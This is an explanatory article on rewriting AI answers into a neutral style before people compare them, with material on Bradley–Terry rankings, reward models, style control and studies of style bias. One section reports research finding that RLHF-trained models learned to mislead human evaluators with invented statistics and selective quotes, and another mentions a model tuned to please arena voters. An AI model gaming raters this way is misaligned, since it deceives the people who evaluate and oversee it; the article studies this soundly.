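# Rewriting AI answers into a neutral style before people compare them

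## What neutral rewriting is and the problem it is meant to solve

Neutral rewriting puts AI answers into the same style before people compare them. A single rewriter, usually a language model, gives every answer to a question the same register, length and format without changing its claims. The people who judge the answers, called raters, see only the rewritten versions. This is meant to help them judge what the answers say without being influenced by length, layout, tone or polish.

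The influence of style on raters matters because developers use raters' judgments to rank AI models and to train new ones. Whatever sways raters therefore also shapes the answers that other people later read. A leaderboard doesn't show whether a model won its votes with correct answers or with tidy headings.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) used this step when comparing research ideas from 49 human experts with ideas from a language model. The researchers worried that style would affect the scores, so they had a language model convert every proposal into the same writing and formatting style before expert reviewers saw it. In a small check, experts who tried to tell AI ideas from human ones were right 50% of the time, which is chance level and suggests that the rewriting hid the source. Since a rewriter can also change what a text says, the first author manually checked that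 the human proposals had kept their content. The reviewers scored proposals one at a time instead of choosing between two. Because every proposal was rewritten, the study cannot show how rewriting affected the scores.

### From votes to rankings and rewards

A preference comparison is a judgment of which of two answers to the same question is better. Comparisons are appealing because they are quick. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), human annotators took a median of 1.92 minutes to make a comparison, against 4.73 minutes to score work with a rubric, a fixed list of criteria. Public "arenas" collect comparisons in bulk by letting visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models side by side, and vote. The French government runs one, Compar:IA, whose July 2026 release contains more than 137,000 decisive votes in French.

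To turn votes into a ranking, analysts commonly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each AI model one number, its strength β, and sets the chance that A beats B equal to the logistic function σ of the difference between their strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

Two equally strong models each win half the time. A lead of 1 in strength gives the stronger model a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2.3 gives it 91%, or odds of ten to one. Fitting the formula means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The formula uses only differences in strength, so the zero point is arbitrary. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which analyses the French votes, puts the average model at 1000 and scales the strengths so that a gap of 400 points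 means odds of ten to one.

A reward model applies the same idea to single answers. It is a model trained on preference comparisons that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. Training adjusts the scores until the answer that people chose tends to score above the one they turned down. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the standard form, here with *r* for the score, *Q* for the question and *R*₁ and *R*₂ for the two answers:

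$$P(R_1 \succ R_2 \mid Q) = \sigma\big(r(Q, R_1) - r(Q, R_2)\big)$$

Developers then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use the reward model because having people rate every answer produced during training would cost too much.

Neither formula includes the reason for a vote. Suppose voters like bold key terms, and model A uses them in every answer while model B never does. The votes A gains from the bold text raise its strength, and the ranking alone doesn't show that this part of its lead has nothing to do with being right. The consequence is worse in training, because a language model that learns from the scores can learn to produce bold text, which may be easier than learning to be right.

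### Where content ends and presentation begins

Neutral rewriting is meant to change an answer's presentation but keep its content. Content is the answer's claims, reasoning and evidence, and the degree of certainty it expresses about them. Presentation, or style, is the answer's wording, tone, length, order and formatting. Many cases are easy to classify; for example, "Great question!" is presentation and the dose of a drug is content.

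Certainty is harder to rewrite neutrally, because words that express it can look like tone. An editor might cut "may" to make a sentence crisper, but in medicine the word can have an exact meaning. The GRADE Working Group, which develops methods for rating medical evidence, has a template for summarizing research findings. In the version in *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2019), a treatment "results in" a large reduction when the evidence is of high certainty, "likely results in" one when the certainty is moderate, and "may result in" one when it is low. An editor who changes "may result in" to "results in" therefore raises the stated certainty from low to high, while leaving the treatment and the size of its effect unchanged.

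Language models can remove hedges when they paraphrase. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology report that listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone. A model asked only to paraphrase the sentence named the disease as the cause. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating the patient for that disease.

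Some hedges convey less than this. Some of the people Santesso and colleagues surveyed complained that "may" is vague, since a reader can take it as "may or may not", and some hedges in machine-written prose are only habit. The same word can therefore be part of the content in one answer and a habit in another, and a rewriter has to tell which it is. Length and order cause similar trouble. Shortening an answer to match the one it is compared with can remove padding, or it can remove the one caveat the reader needed. Numbering is only formatting in a list of the benefits of exercise, but in a list of steps for shutting off a gas supply, the order is part of the claim.

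### The evidence that presentation sways raters

In *Style over Substance* (released in 2023 and published in 2025), Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji describe an early experiment on how judges weigh accuracy against polish. They had crowd workers, experts and language models compare machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Some answers contained factual errors, while others were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Those with factual errors ranked above those that were only too short or ungrammatical. Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgments of accuracy and other qualities instead of one overall verdict. The language models' judgments improved significantly, especially on factual accuracy, but the crowd workers' did not. Asking human raters to judge accuracy separately may therefore not be enough, which is a reason to consider removing the distracting features instead. Tone can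 be one of those features, since *Human feedback is not gold standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that an assertive style skews how many factual errors human annotators see.

The largest recent body of evidence on ordinary voters is French. Zilinskas and colleagues measured the formatting, length and language of the answers in 127,092 votes across 116 models. They then estimated how each feature was associated with winning, controlling for the other features and for which model wrote the answer. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical-sized difference between two answers, was associated with 11.0% better odds of winning for bold text, 16.8% for variety of vocabulary and 8.3% for length. In a single vote, 11% better odds are a modest advantage, raising an even chance of winning to 52.6%. But a model with that advantage in every answer would gain about 18 points on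 the 400-point scale.

These associations could reflect real differences in quality rather than bias. A writer who puts the key terms in bold may also have understood which terms are key. Length is especially hard to separate from quality, because longer answers are often more complete. In *JudgmentBench*, human annotators picked the output of higher intended quality more often than chance, and by one estimate about 66% of that advantage was associated with length. But those outputs were also longer, so the figure does not mean that two thirds of the annotators' apparent ability to recognize quality was a bias towards long texts. *JudgmentBench* gives the same caution.

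Controlled pairs avoid this problem, and human raters look better when tested with them. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to produce two versions of an answer that differed mainly in one feature, which one version exaggerated. The features were length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, and the majority of three judgments decided each pair. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between the exaggerated feature and the human choice was −0.12, so people leaned slightly against it. For a reward model it was +0.36. List structure was the exception, because people liked it too. Language models acting as judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, whereas people chose it about half the time.

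These results differ from the French votes partly because the two measure different things. People easily spot and dislike padding that someone has added on purpose, whereas arena voters judge length, layout and substance together. But the gap between −0.12 and +0.36 also suggests that some of what is taken for human bias arises later, when a reward model amplifies a faint pattern in the votes. In a sample of the human-labelled data used to train these reward models, people chose the structured answer in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer was structured. The reward models and model judges in the study favoured structure in 89.5% of the controlled pairs. Findings about model judges or reward models are therefore weak evidence about people, and vice versa.

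An often-cited experiment from 2024 carried the worry from voting to training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models with RLHF and had people judge their output before and after. In a reading task, 35 evaluators saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with its argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it against tests of their own. Training barely improved correctness, but it raised human approval by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points. The telling figure is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as right:

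| Training signal | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reviewed the experiment's code and found two serious problems in the reading task. The reward model scored each argument without access to the story that the question was about. The language model was also trained on stories cut so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. Without that information, the model could learn only to sound right. They reran the reading task with the arena-vote reward model, using whole stories,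 a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

The critics did not repeat the human study, and their rerun does not isolate the cause. When they reintroduced the missing-text problem but kept the newer model, accuracy fell to near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Wen and colleagues replied in a longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that cutting long inputs is common in training software, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters have no time to check long documents. Wen and colleagues stand by their claim.

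The 2024 figures are best read as weak evidence of how far ordinary training teaches models to mislead, but they are still informative about people. When evaluators had three minutes to judge a fluent argument for a wrong answer, they accepted most of what the trained models produced. Neutral rewriting would only partly address this, because much of what fooled the evaluators was content. Wen and colleagues describe invented statistics, selectively quoted passages, and arguments that were more coherent than before. A faithful rewriter would keep an invented statistic.

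### An invented example

The following two invented answers address whether boiling tap water removes lead. Answer A is terse but correct, and answer B is polished but wrong.

| | As written | After neutral rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | no. boiling doesn't take lead out, probably leaves it a bit stronger bc some water boils off. get a filter certified for lead | Boiling does not remove lead from water. It probably raises the concentration slightly, because some water evaporates. The remedy is a filter certified for lead. |
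| Answer B | Great question! **Yes, boiling removes lead.** Here's how to do it: (1) Bring the water to a **full rolling boil**. (2) Keep it there for **five minutes**, so the heat breaks the lead down. (3) Let it cool and enjoy clean, safe water! | Boiling removes lead from water. The water should boil fully for five minutes, because the heat breaks the lead down. After cooling, it is safe to drink. |

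Before rewriting, A looks like a text message and B looks carefully written. Afterward, the two are nearly the same length, have the same flat register, and contradict each other in their first sentences. The rewrite removes the greeting, bold type and slang, but keeps A's "probably" and B's false claim about heat because they are part of the answers' content.

A rater still has to know, or find out, that lead is an element and that a kitchen stove can't break it down, because rewriting doesn't add any facts. Rewriting may even make B more convincing, since it removes exclamation marks that could have made a wary reader suspicious.

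### Three positions

Some people would rewrite the answers so that raters compare only their content. Others would leave the answers as written and use regression to estimate how much style affected the votes. Arena, which operates the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, has added this adjustment, called style control, to its rankings. A third view is that presentation is part of the answer, since a clear layout helps the reader, and that a vote for it is no mistake. *compar:IA* (2026), by the French arena's own team, describes stylistic bias as "difficult to disentangle from genuine user preference". One dispute between these positions is about values, because people disagree on whether a judgment of quality should reward an answer for being pleasant and easy to read. The other disputes can be tested: whether rewriting removes the effect of style, whether it preserves the content, including hedges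 such as "probably", and whether raters who see the right-hand column of the table are more likely to choose answer A.

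## The case for rewriting: raters should compare content alone

The argument for neutral rewriting is that a feature can't decide a vote if both answers share it. If both have the same headings, or none, a rater can't prefer one for its headings.

### A simple model of a vote

The formula that turns votes into rankings needs only a small change to express this argument. Suppose an answer's appeal to a rater is the sum of two numbers, *c* for its content and *s* for its style. The chance that the rater chooses A over B is then

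$$P(\text{rater chooses } A) = \sigma\big((c_A - c_B) + (s_A - s_B)\big)$$

If answer A's content is better than answer B's by 1 but its style is worse by 1.5, A scores 0.5 lower overall. A then has a 38% chance of being chosen, so most raters choose the answer with the worse content. If a rewriter gives both answers the same style, only the content difference remains, and A's chance rises to 73%.

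How much rewriting helps depends on the rater, because *c* measures how much the content appeals to that person, not whether it is true. A rater who knows nothing about lead may choose at random between the two rewritten tap-water answers. This is a modest improvement, since they might have chosen the wrong answer before because of its bold type.

The argument also assumes that the rewriter leaves the content alone. If rewriting changes the appeal of A's content by *e*<sub>A</sub> and that of B's content by *e*<sub>B</sub>, the chance becomes

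$$P(\text{rater chooses } A) = \sigma\big((c_A - c_B) + (e_A - e_B)\big)$$

An imperfect rewriter can still allow a fair comparison if it affects both answers equally, because changes of the same size cancel out. Using the same instructions for both answers doesn't guarantee this. A model told to write 50 words has to cut a 100-word answer and expand a 25-word one, so it may drop a caveat from the long answer and add a reason that the writer of the short one never gave.

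A rewriter that treats both answers equally can also make the better one harder to identify. If it summarizes so heavily that half the difference in content disappears, A's chance of being preferred in the example falls from 73% to 62%. Researchers would then need roughly four times as many votes to show with the same confidence that A is better.

Adding the two numbers is a simplification, because a good layout can help a rater understand the content. The choice of shared style therefore matters, since a dense style could hide a difference that was obvious in the original answers.

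Rewriting has some practical advantages over adjusting the votes. A regression can correct only for features someone has measured, such as length or the amount of bold text, whereas a rewriter replaces all the wording and so can also change features that are hard to measure, such as an assured tone. Rewriting also suits small studies, which may have too few votes to estimate the effects of style. The analysts of the French arena had a very large number of votes, but a panel of experts may produce only a few hundred judgments. Finally, rewriting can hide who wrote an answer, which matters if raters have opinions about AI writing.

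### The procedure

The first step is to set the target style. For the two answers about lead, the target might be plain prose of about 25 words, with no lists or bold type. Length is the hardest part to set. A fixed length forces the rewriter to pad short answers, and the padding may include new claims. A maximum length avoids padding but leaves short answers short, so raters can still prefer the longer answer.

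The researchers then write a prompt, which has to cover what the rewriter may change and what it must keep. For the tap-water answers, it could read: "Rewrite this answer as plain prose of about 25 words. Remove greetings, slang, lists and bold type. Keep every claim, even one that looks wrong, and keep words such as 'probably' that limit a claim." Without the last sentence, a capable model might fix the statement that heat breaks lead down. After this silent correction, raters would compare two correct answers without knowing that one of them had been wrong.

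The same model rewrites every answer with the same prompt and settings, even if the answer already fits the target style. If researchers rewrote only the untidy answers, raters could learn to recognize the rewriter's prose and treat it as a sign of a poor original. The rewriter should also receive one answer at a time, so that it can't copy a fact from one answer into the other.

The next step is to check that the rewritten texts no longer reveal their source. Judges read a set of them, half from each source, and guess where each came from. Accuracy near 50% suggests that they can't tell, but a small test gives only a rough estimate. Ten correct guesses out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 27% to 73%, while 100 out of 200 narrow the range to between 43% and 57%. Answers can also differ in style even when judges can't identify the source, since one answer can be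 twice as long as another from the same model.

The researchers also have to check that each rewrite preserves the content. Someone compares it with the original, claim by claim, and looks for anything missing, added or stated with a different degree of confidence. This should catch changes such as "may" becoming "does". The check has to cover answers from every source, because a rewriter may improve one writer's text and damage another's. The raters see the answers only after this check, in random order and without names.

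### Research ideas from people and from AI

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* followed most of this procedure. The 49 human experts specialized in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Each had ten days to write one research proposal and earned $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best proposals. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 49 proposals on the same topics. The first author then picked the 49 best AI proposals by hand to form a third set, because the system's own ranking might have missed some.

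Much of the standardization happened before the rewriting. People and AI wrote their proposals from the same template, with sections for the problem, motivation, method, experiment plan, test cases and fallback plan. Every proposal therefore had to cover the same kinds of material, so the rewriter had fewer differences to remove.

A group of 79 experts then wrote 298 reviews, spending about 32 minutes on each. Between two and four of them reviewed each proposal and scored it from 1 to 10. These are the averages over all reviews:

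| Score | Human proposals | AI proposals | AI proposals picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI's lead in novelty was statistically significant whether the researchers treated each review, each proposal or each reviewer as one data point. For the proposals that the AI system ranked highest, the lead in excitement was significant in two of these three analyses. The differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness were not significant in any of them.

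Rewriting gave all the proposals the same register and layout, so a sceptic can't easily attribute the AI's lead in novelty to smoother prose. It doesn't show whether the reviewers judged the ideas correctly, which the team planned to test by having researchers carry them out.

The rewriting prompt shows how difficult it is to leave content alone. It limits the model to changes in wording and formatting, such as punctuation, line breaks, bullet points and informal phrases, and lists things to protect, including examples in brackets, data sources and the names of methods. But it also requires some changes of substance. The model had to replace any version of Claude with Claude 3.5 and any version of LLaMA, Meta's family of models, with LLaMA-3, so a proposal that relied on an outdated model would have looked current to the reviewers. It also had to delete numeric citations, such as "[3]",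 but keep those that named an author. Two writers who relied on the same earlier work could therefore appear to have different amounts of support, depending only on how they had cited it.

These edits are small, and the first author checked the human proposals, which guards against their losing content in the rewrite. But we can't tell from that check whether the rewriter improved the AI proposals, for example by making a vague step sound more definite.

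A bigger gap in the procedure is that it doesn't control length. The human proposals averaged 902 words and the AI proposals 1,186. The table with these figures doesn't specify whether the researchers counted the words before or after rewriting. It lists them next to the hours that people spent writing, as a sign of effort, which suggests that they describe the proposals as submitted. The rewriting removed much of the difference in register and layout, but the difference in length probably reached the reviewers either way, because the prompt sets no target length and tells the rewriter not to remove details. Some of the extra words may also have been useful content, so cutting them could have introduced a different bias.

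If the lengths follow a bell curve, a judge who attributed every proposal over about 1,040 words to AI would be right about 72% of the time. The experts in the small source-guessing test were right 50% of the time. They may not have thought of using length, or the proposals they saw may have been more alike than average. Either way, a reviewer who can't identify the source may still be more impressed by a longer proposal.

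Another part of the study suggests that some signs of quality remain in a shared format, although the judges were models. The researchers converted 1,200 conference submissions into the proposal format and paired accepted papers with rejected ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted paper in 71.4% of pairs and GPT-4o in 61.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Acceptance is a rough measure of quality, and some of the papers may have been in the models' training data.

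The proposals' human reviewers agreed with one another 56.1% of the time, compared with 71.9% for reviewers of the conference papers. To measure this, the researchers split each proposal's reviewers into two groups, used one group's scores to identify the top and bottom quarters of the proposals, and tested how well the other group's scores separated them. The researchers think agreement was lower because ideas are harder to judge without experimental results. Rewriting could also have contributed by removing cues that reviewers tend to respond to in the same way. If so, the lower agreement would partly be a sign that the rewriting worked, but it could equally mean that the reviewers had lost useful information. The study can't distinguish these explanations because nobody reviewed the original versions.

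### Two studies that used shorter forms

*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied rewriting to much shorter texts. Human teams of three or six people had up to 12 minutes to solve a problem such as reducing plastic waste or keeping employees from leaving. Teams of AI models worked on the same problems. GPT-4.1 then rewrote all the ideas, 341 from people and 4,541 from AI teams. Five trained raters scored each rewritten idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing its source.

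The researchers measured creativity by rescaling the novelty and usefulness scores to run from 0 to 1, then multiplying them. AI teams averaged 0.297 and human teams 0.151, a gap of about one and a half standard deviations. Nearly all of the gap came from novelty, on which AI teams scored 0.532 and human teams 0.309. The two groups scored about the same for usefulness.

The rewriting prompt asks for plain, third-person language and fewer than 100 words. AI teams that held an open discussion had already summarized their idea in 80 to 100 words, so the rewriter had little to cut. It cut more from longer ideas. Ideas that were already brief were to stay at about their original length, so a two-sentence idea from a human team could still appear beside a 95-word idea from an AI team.

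This prompt also lets the rewriter change content much more than the research-proposal prompt does. When an idea described turning one concept into another, the rewriter had to discard the first concept. When an idea listed many technical components, the rewriter had to focus on the main mechanism and benefits. Hu and colleagues wanted to remove signs of AI authorship, including heavy jargon and invented brand names. But if AI ideas contain more technical detail, the instruction about technical components removes more from them. That could hurt AI ideas by deleting what made them practical, or help them by making confusing ones clear.

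Some signs of an idea's source survived the rewriting. The prompt included an instruction to remove branded terms, yet the rewritten ideas with the highest scores include "Reality Reboot Pods" and "AquaVerse Odyssey", both from AI. A rater who noticed such names could have guessed the source. GPT-4.1, which did the rewriting, was also a member of many of the AI teams. It may have had less to change in ideas it had written itself, so using one rewriter did not ensure that all ideas were treated alike.

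In a third study, *Caesar*, Liang, Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2026) built an AI agent, also called Caesar, that explores the web and writes creative answers to open-ended questions. To compare it with Google's Gemini 3 Deep Research, they had a language model reduce each answer to two paragraphs, one summarizing the main idea in two or three sentences and the other explaining in three or four why it was creative. Twenty-three people then made 112 comparisons in total, each time choosing the more creative of two anonymous summaries.

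Five to seven sentences come to perhaps 100 to 170 words, while even the short versions that the researchers prepared for a separate test could run to 450. Compressing answers this much prevents raters from rewarding length or elaborate structure, but it also means that the rewriter decides which idea represents the answer, so raters may have seen only one idea from an answer that had three good ones.

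The second paragraph departs further from neutral rewriting, because the prompt calls for a "convincing argument" and includes the instruction to "write to persuade a skeptical reader". The raters were therefore judging the rewriter's case for each idea as well as the idea itself. Both answers received the same kind of advocacy, but skilled advocacy may help a weak idea more than a strong one, which would narrow the difference between them.

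The raters preferred Caesar in 63 comparisons and Gemini in 49. In the model of a vote, that 56% share corresponds to a lead of only 0.25. If the raters had no overall preference and all the votes were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. Preferences were much stronger on some questions. Caesar won 20 to 2 on applying the structure of calculus to cooking and 18 to 5 on how human culture would differ if people had echolocation instead of colour vision. It lost 5 to 18 on inventing a new emotion and 7 to 15 on inventing a business. Raters could evidently still find differences between the short summaries, but the votes aren't enough to tell how much of the difference came from the original answers and how much from the rewriter's choices.

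Liang and colleagues treat the result as support for their model judges, which had also put Caesar ahead. But the model judges scored the full answers as written, while the people compared rewritten summaries, so the change of judge, the change of text, or both could explain any agreement or disagreement between them.

Neither Caesar's rater study nor the comparison of human and AI teams can show that rewriting improved the judgments. To find out, researchers would have to give some raters the original texts and others the rewritten ones, then compare both sets of judgments with an independent measure of quality. Such a measure is hard to find for creative ideas. Factual questions are a better test because they have known answers.

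## The case for keeping the original text and adjusting the votes

People who run public rankings have a good reason to leave the answers unchanged, because voters should see what users see. Someone who asks a chatbot about lead in tap water gets headings and a friendly opening along with the facts. Voters who saw a neutral rewrite would be judging a text that no user receives. If style sways the votes, analysts can estimate the effect afterwards and remove it from the scores.

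Keeping the original text also lets analysts use the same votes to produce one ranking with the adjustment and one without it, and apply new adjustments to votes cast years ago. Researchers who rewrite answers have to choose the shared style in advance, and if they choose badly, they need new judgments. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the ranking code and a fraction of the data are public, so outsiders can check the regression by rerunning it on the released votes.

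### How style control works

Sports rankings often allow for home advantage, so that a win at home counts for a little less than a win away. Style control treats a longer or more heavily formatted answer in much the same way, by adding style terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f\Big)$$

Here *z*<sub>f</sub> measures how much more of feature *f* answer A has than answer B, and the coefficient γ<sub>f</sub> measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. The analysts fit the strengths and the coefficients together.

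The research group LMSYS, which then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced the method there in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* lists four features: length in tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Raw differences in these counts would mislead. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens are about equally long, while one of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20, yet both pairs differ by 20 tokens. LMSYS therefore divides each difference by the sum:

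$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

This gives about 0.02 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. A final rescaling makes a value of 1 equal to one standard deviation across all votes.

The regression can separate style from strength because no model always writes the same way. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer than its opponent's, the regression attributes those extra wins to length. The model's estimated strength then reflects the wins that style doesn't account for.

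Suppose model A is weaker than model B by 0.3 but has written a longer answer with more formatting. The counts below and the standard deviations (0.25 for length and 0.5 for the other features) are invented. The coefficients are LMSYS's from 2024.

| Feature | Answer A | Answer B | Difference divided by sum | In standard deviations | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 600 | 200 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.249 | 0.498 |
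| Lists | 8 | 2 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| Headers | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Bold passages | 7 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.019 | 0.015 |

The contributions add up to 0.57, which outweighs A's deficit of 0.3. A therefore has a 57% chance of winning this vote, compared with 43% if the two answers had matched on all four features. Because A is the predicted winner, a win raises its score only a little, while a loss lowers it more than it would without the adjustment.

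### From the 2024 coefficients to the 2026 leaderboard

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had the largest effect. One standard deviation of extra length raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, while the same increase in lists raised it to just under 51%. Leaving length out of the regression more than tripled the coefficient for lists, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

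Including all four features in the regression changed some models' ranks substantially. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. ChatGPT-4o stayed first, but on a subset of hard prompts Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie with it.

Those coefficients describe the voters and models of 2024, and other votes give different ones. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, had ten AI agents train chatbots, which people compared in two rounds of voting. They estimated the same four coefficients for each round. Lists had the largest coefficient in the first round (0.294), and length had the largest in the second (0.394). The coefficient for bold text fell from 0.223 to about zero. The two analyses used only 795 and 1,096 votes, so much of this variation may be noise. LMArena (2025), as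 Arena was then called, found the coefficients on its far larger platform fairly stable between April and July 2025.

Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. For text, images, search and documents, the ranking history Arena released in 2026 includes versions with and without the adjustment. Search became an exception to the default in August 2025, when Arena returned to the ordinary formula because style affected votes on search answers differently, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

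In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* tried adding the number of emoji and the answer's tone to Arena's list of features. A language model sorted tone into five classes from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But after adjustment for the other features, the coefficients for tone were small, between −0.043 and 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. The coefficient for emoji was close to zero.

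An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that dropped under this adjustment. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version "to optimize for human preference". The episode illustrates why some defence against the influence of style is useful in an arena, since a developer can tune a model to please voters.

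LMArena planned to extend the tone adjustment to every category of the leaderboard. But the changelog for July 2025 to late October 2026 has no entry about adding tone or emoji to the default ranking. Huang and colleagues still used the original four features when they followed Arena's method in October 2026.

In May 2026, Arena added two terms to its regression for text, images, search and documents, each to account for a bias unrelated to style. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through, and found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat.

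Other rankings have adopted the method with their own lists of style features. The French arena applies style control by default. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and the time an answer takes to load. On that platform, answers won 20% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing answer and 67% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens longer.

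### Two methods for model judges

AlpacaEval is a test in which a model judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed set of reference answers. Models could raise their scores by writing longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for this with regression, as style control does, but adjusts only for length. For each model, the regression predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between its answer and the reference. Removing the length term and averaging the predictions gives an estimate of how often the model would win if the answers were equally long.

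*RainbowPO* (2024) reports that this adjustment for length raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the model judge's bias toward longer answers had made its rankings differ from those of human voters. It is weaker evidence that the adjusted scores measure quality, because Chatbot Arena did not yet adjust its own votes for length.

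Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, argue that correcting for length after the judgment is unreliable. Their method, AdapAlpaca, matches lengths before the judgment instead. GPT-4 writes five reference answers to each question, one in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge then compares the unedited answer under test with the reference from the same band.

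To compare the two methods, they had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval questions under three instructions: to be concise, to be detailed, or to be detailed, relevant and logical. GPT-4 was also the judge, and 25 people who work with language models judged the same answers. The figures show how often the tested answers won:

| Instruction | People, original references | Length-controlled estimate | People, matched references | GPT-4, matched references |
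|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 58.9% | 57.8% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 56.0% | 55.4% |

The length-controlled estimate predicts the result for answers of equal length, so it should differ from people's votes on the original references. Hu, Song and colleagues find differences of up to 24 points, which they take as a sign of serious problems with the estimate. People's votes on length-matched references are a fairer comparison, and the estimate differs from those by only about 5 to 7 points. GPT-4's direct judgments of the matched pairs are even closer, within about 1 point of people's votes.

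Matching therefore looks more accurate than regression in this test, but it is harder to use elsewhere. It needs reference answers of every length, which an arena doesn't have when two models answer a visitor's new question. The length bands are also so wide that a 20-word answer can be matched with a 190-word one.

### When the regression removes quality

The comparison with home advantage fails in one respect. Home matches are assigned regardless of how good the teams are, but a model's answer may be longer because it contains more useful content. LMSYS acknowledges this, giving the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

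Voters could be indifferent to length but like explanations. If each standard deviation of extra length brought explanation worth 0.25 in appeal, the regression would give length a coefficient of about 0.25, almost exactly what LMSYS found. Models that explain well would then lose credit for their explanations. The votes can't distinguish these voters from people who simply like long answers.

Results from *RSI Arena* are consistent with the idea that longer answers can have more substance. Between the two rounds, the agents received the votes on their own models and trained them further. One model's median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens, and its deficit against a reference model shrank from 207 points to 35. These scores were already adjusted for length and formatting, so the longer answers probably had better content, though the adjustment may have been too weak for such a large change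 in length.

Scale AI's adjustment for loading time has the same problem. Its voters tended to prefer answers that loaded slowly, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. But some models are slow because they reason at length before answering, and Claude models with this extended thinking did better on difficult questions than the same models without it. Adjusting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from 2nd to 7th, and part of that fall may be a penalty for reasoning that improved its answers.

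If style control mostly removed bias, adjusted rankings should agree better with tests that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this with the French data. For the 38 models that also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the unadjusted ranking correlated with the index at 0.717. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, and adjusting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.635. Adjusting for formatting also lowered the correlation with each of six other benchmarks. All these differences are small enough to be chance, so the test shows no clear harm from the adjustment and no sign of a benefit.

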